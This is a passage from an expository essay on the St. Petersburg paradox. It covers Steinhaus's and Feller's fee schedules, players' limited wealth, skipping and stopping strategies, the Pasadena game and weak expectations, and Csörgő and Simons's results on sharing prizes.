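Fees and prizes have the same long-run frequencies, so the fee equals the prize in 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3 of the games. Paul, who pays the fees, gains in another third and loses in the remaining third.

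But the two claims are hard to combine. If the man always ignores prizes that need more than 20 tosses, a round is worth at most 20 ducats to him. From game 1,048,576 on, Steinhaus's fees always average more than 20 ducats, so the man is overpaying by his own reckoning and should not have agreed to play indefinitely.

He can avoid this by ignoring fewer outcomes when he plays more games. In 1,048,576 games, the chance that at least one goes past toss 20 is about 63 per cent, which is too high to neglect. Nicholas Smith's modern version of Buffon's proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, allows for this. Smith holds that every lottery has some probability threshold below which a rational person may ignore an outcome, and that the threshold can differ between lotteries. The man could then name 20 ducats for one round and still accept a long series. But Smith's principle only permits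 people to ignore small probabilities, so a Paul who considers them all and pays a fortune for one round does not violate it. Steinhaus's story may therefore describe a sensible person without giving others a reason to do as he does.

### Limited purses

Paul must have the money for a large fee when it is due. Suppose Peter lets him play on credit until game 1,048,576 and then wants that game's fee of 2,097,152 ducats in cash. Paul can pay it out of his winnings only if his prizes so far cover every fee to date, including this one. The chance that they don't is about 0.44. To be certain of affording all the games up to and including this one, he would have to start with 20,971,522 ducats, because every earlier prize might be only 2 ducats, though that is extremely unlikely. To be certain of affording the first eight games, he would need 26 ducats.

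Paul's wealth also affects how much a single round is worth to him. Daniel Bernoulli proposed measuring a gain by how much it adds to the logarithm of the player's wealth, so a ducat matters less to a rich player than to a poor one. Huang computed the resulting values for several levels of wealth. Doubling Huang's wealth levels and prizes to fit the present game makes a round worth about 12 ducats to someone who owns 2,000 and about 22 to someone who owns 2 million. The poorer player would refuse game 8, which costs 16 ducats, and the richer player would refuse game 16, which costs 32.

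Peter's purse is limited too. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game a liar, since nobody has an indefinitely large bank. If Peter can pay at most 2^30 ducats (about a billion) in a game, the expected prize is 31 ducats, and the classical rule gives a constant fee after all. Steinhaus's list would then overcharge the player in the long run. For game 2^30, Peter would charge 2^31 ducats, twice the largest prize he could pay.

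Hájek and Michael Smithson pointed out that a limit on what Peter can pay helps an expected-value maximizer only if he is certain of the limit. If he assigns any nonzero probability to Peter being able to pay every prize, his expectation is infinite again.

### Skipping and stopping

Steinhaus's average man pays the large fees when they come due, but a player with a choice would avoid them, for instance by stopping just before a round whose number is a power of 2, as Huang noted.

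Paul does even better if he can sit out rounds. He can play only the odd-numbered games, which cost 2 ducats each. The smallest prize is 2 ducats, so he never loses money, and he makes a profit half the time. If he accepts some risk, he can play every game that costs 8 ducats or less. He then plays seven games out of eight, at an average fee of about 3.43 ducats, however long he continues. His average winnings keep growing like the logarithm of the number of games played, so Peter is again, in effect, charging a constant fee that is too low.

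If the fee is constant, Paul gains nothing by skipping rounds, because every round costs the same and he can't predict the prizes. Steinhaus's fees vary predictably, so Paul can choose which ones to pay. Skipping rounds doesn't change how often each prize comes up in the rounds he plays, but it changes how often he pays each fee, and the game was called fair only because those frequencies matched.

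Even without skipping games, Paul has an advantage if he can quit when he likes. He is ahead after game 1 with probability 1/2, since he pays 2 ducats and wins at least 4 half the time. The chance that he is ahead after at least one of the first three games is 3/4. With unlimited credit and time, he can reach any profit with probability 1, because he will keep winning prizes much larger than his total fees to date.

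Steinhaus could answer that none of this applies to his proposal, because his fees make sense only as a price for the whole sequence. Paul must agree to play every round up to a number fixed beforehand, as Feller also required. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle what a person should pay for a single round. The players must also agree on the number of rounds, though Paul would prefer 1,023 and Peter 1,024.

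Peter could avoid the trouble with predictable fees by using a second coin. Once Paul has agreed to a round, Peter tosses this coin until it lands heads and charges 2^k ducats if the first head comes on toss k. Paul can then no longer pick out the cheap rounds. For any number of games fixed in advance, the two players are equally likely to be ahead, which Steinhaus's list does not achieve. But Paul is now paying for one St. Petersburg game with another. This exchange is fair by symmetry whatever the game is worth, so it does not give a price in ducats.

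### Can a long-run price guide a single choice?

Steinhaus and Feller both priced the game by what happens over many repetitions. Decision theorists have argued about whether such a price should bind someone who plays only once, mostly in connection with a relative of the St. Petersburg game. In the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004, Peter again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss k, he pays Paul 2^k/k ducats when k is odd, and Paul pays him 2^k/k ducats when k is even. Adding the terms of the expectation in the order of the tosses gives

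1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ... = ln 2,

or about 0.69 ducats. But adding the same terms in another order can give any other number, or an infinite sum, and nothing in the rules of the game favours one order. The Pasadena game therefore has no expectation at all, finite or infinite.

Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, proposed valuing such games by their "weak expectation", the number to which the average payoff converges in probability. For the Pasadena game, this number is ln 2. If Paul fixes a large enough number of rounds in advance and pays slightly more than ln 2 for each, he will very probably end up behind. Easwaran concluded that Paul should also use ln 2 as his guide for a single round.

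Sprenger and Heesen (2011), in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, objected to that last step. Easwaran neglects the small chance that the average is far from ln 2 even after a great many rounds. But if Paul may neglect improbable outcomes, he could neglect only the very bad averages, and the expectation would be infinite because the large gains remain. If he neglected only the very good averages, the expectation would be minus infinity. Neglecting both kinds evenly would give a moderate value, but Easwaran would need a reason to prefer that choice beyond the outcomes' low probability. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, used a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of a single play.

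Sprenger and Heesen then supposed that utility is bounded, meaning that no amount of money can be worth more to a person than some fixed maximum. Every game then has a finite expected utility, though people with different tastes may reasonably put different prices on it. If Peter pays Paul the average payoff of n rounds instead of the payoff of one, and the game has a weak expectation, everyone's price for this averaged game approaches the weak expectation as n grows. This is because the average is very probably close to the weak expectation when n is large, and the exceptions can't matter much because their utility is bounded.

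Neither side of this debate can set a price for the St. Petersburg game, because the game has no finite weak expectation. By Feller's theorem, the average prize over n games grows like Log n, so the chance that it exceeds any given constant tends to 1. Under bounded utility, everyone's price for the average prize therefore grows without limit as n increases.

Subtracting Steinhaus's fees doesn't make players agree on whether to accept the averaged contract. However many rounds it covers, Paul still has a substantial chance of ending up behind, so a player who minds losses far more than he enjoys gains can refuse it while another player accepts.

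Feller's and Steinhaus's fees are therefore defined only for a series of games. Feller's price for a game depends on how many games there are, and Steinhaus's depends on the game's position in the series. If Peter had started Steinhaus's list one game later, game 1,024 would have cost Paul 2 ducats instead of 2,048.

### Comparing one infinite expectation with another

A more modest aim is to compare options without pricing each one. In 2008, Mark Colyvan proposed taking the difference between two options' payoffs in each possible outcome and computing the expectation of those differences. His example is the Petrograd game, which always pays 1 ducat more than the St. Petersburg game on the same tosses. Both games have infinite expectations, but the relative expectation is 1 ducat in favour of Petrograd. In *Decision Theory without Finite Standard Expected Value* (2016), Lauwers and Vallentyne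 combined and extended Colyvan's relative expectations and Easwaran's weak expectations.

Colyvan's method can rank the two fee schedules. Over 1,024 games, the prizes are the same under either schedule, so Feller's is better for Paul by exactly 2,048 ducats. The method can't show that either schedule is too expensive, because the relative expectation of playing over not playing is still infinite.

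Averaging over repetitions doesn't let us compare two separately tossed St. Petersburg games either. In n rounds of each, at least one prize above n ducats is likely, and it shifts the average difference by more than a ducat. The difference therefore has no weak expectation, although the two games are obviously equally good. *Flummoxing expectations* (Wilkinson 2024) shows that extensions of expected utility theory often fail to rank options even where the right ranking seems obvious.

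A result by Csörgő and Simons does bear on repeated play. Two players who each play one St. Petersburg game can agree beforehand to split their total winnings equally. If expectations were finite, this would leave each player's expected prize unchanged. In the St. Petersburg game, sharing makes both players better off, in the sense that an equal share stochastically dominates a single prize. For example, a player wins more than 4 ducats with probability 1/4 when playing alone and 7/16 when sharing.

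The proof needs only a little arithmetic. Call the two prizes X and Y.

1. If X and Y are equal, each player's share is simply X. If they differ, the share is half the larger prize plus half the smaller.
2. Let Z be X when the prizes are equal and half the larger prize when they differ. Z equals 2^j if both prizes are 2^j, which has probability 1/4^j, or if the larger is 2^(j+1) and the other is smaller, which has probability 1/2^j − 1/4^j. These add up to 1/2^j, so Z has exactly the distribution of a St. Petersburg prize.
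3. Each share is therefore a St. Petersburg prize plus an extra amount that is never negative, namely half the smaller prize whenever the two differ. The expectation of this extra is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 ducat.

Sharing the prizes doesn't change their total, and whenever the prizes differ, the luckier player would have done better to keep his own. Before playing, both can still prefer to share. The dominance argument doesn't use expectations, so someone who distrusts infinite expectations should also accept it.

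To measure the benefit in general, Csörgő and Simons compared the chances of winning more than x ducats under each arrangement and integrated the difference over all x. When the expectations are finite, this gives the ordinary difference between them. With equal thirds among three players, however, the integral does not settle on any value, and neither arrangement dominates the other, because three times a power of 2 is never a power of 2. For each of the three players to get at least 2^m ducats, their winnings must total at least 3·2^m. For large m, that nearly always takes a single prize of 4·2^m or more, and the chance that one of them wins it is about 1.5/2^m. A player on his own has a better chance than this of winning at least 2^m ducats, 2/2^m, but a worse chance of winning *more* than 2^m, only 1/2^m. The advantage switches back and forth like this at every power of 2.

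Three players can still gain by sharing unequally, for example if each keeps half his prize and gives a quarter to each of the others. Csörgő and Simons proved that a rotating scheme of this kind has a definite added value exactly when every share is zero or a power of 2 (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on). The added value in ducats is then the entropy of the shares, −Σ p·Log p, which measures how evenly they are spread.

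| Players | Shares of the prizes that each player receives | Added value in ducats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1/4 four times | 2 |
| 5 | 1/4 three times, 1/8 twice | 2.25 |
| 8 | 1/8 eight times | 3 |

Dominance depends to some extent on the coin being fair. Kevei's *Generalized n-Paul paradox* studies coins that land heads with some other probability and prizes that grow to match. Sharing schemes with a definite added value still dominate playing alone for two players, but generally not for three or more. Suppose heads has probability 2/3 and the prizes are 3, 9, 27 and so on. Equal thirds among three players then have an added value of 2 ducats, yet a player's chance of receiving at least 9 ducats falls from 0.333 to 0.309. Whether he should share therefore depends on how much he trusts the integral that defines the added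 value.

With the fair coin, sharing also makes the large fees easier to afford. If 1,024 players each take one of the first 1,024 games on Steinhaus's list and split the fees and prizes equally, each pays 12 ducats, and nobody has to pay the largest fee of 2,048 alone.

The average of 2^r prizes has the same distribution whether 2^r players win them or Paul wins them all, and it is worth r ducats more than a single prize. Csörgő and Simons took this as a reason to vary fees with the number of games, in short series as well as long ones. Steinhaus's average fee and Feller's price per game both rise by exactly r ducats between one game and 2^r games. This comparison does not determine the fee for a single game. If Peter added 2 million ducats to every fee, the increase from one game to 2^r games would still be r ducats per game.
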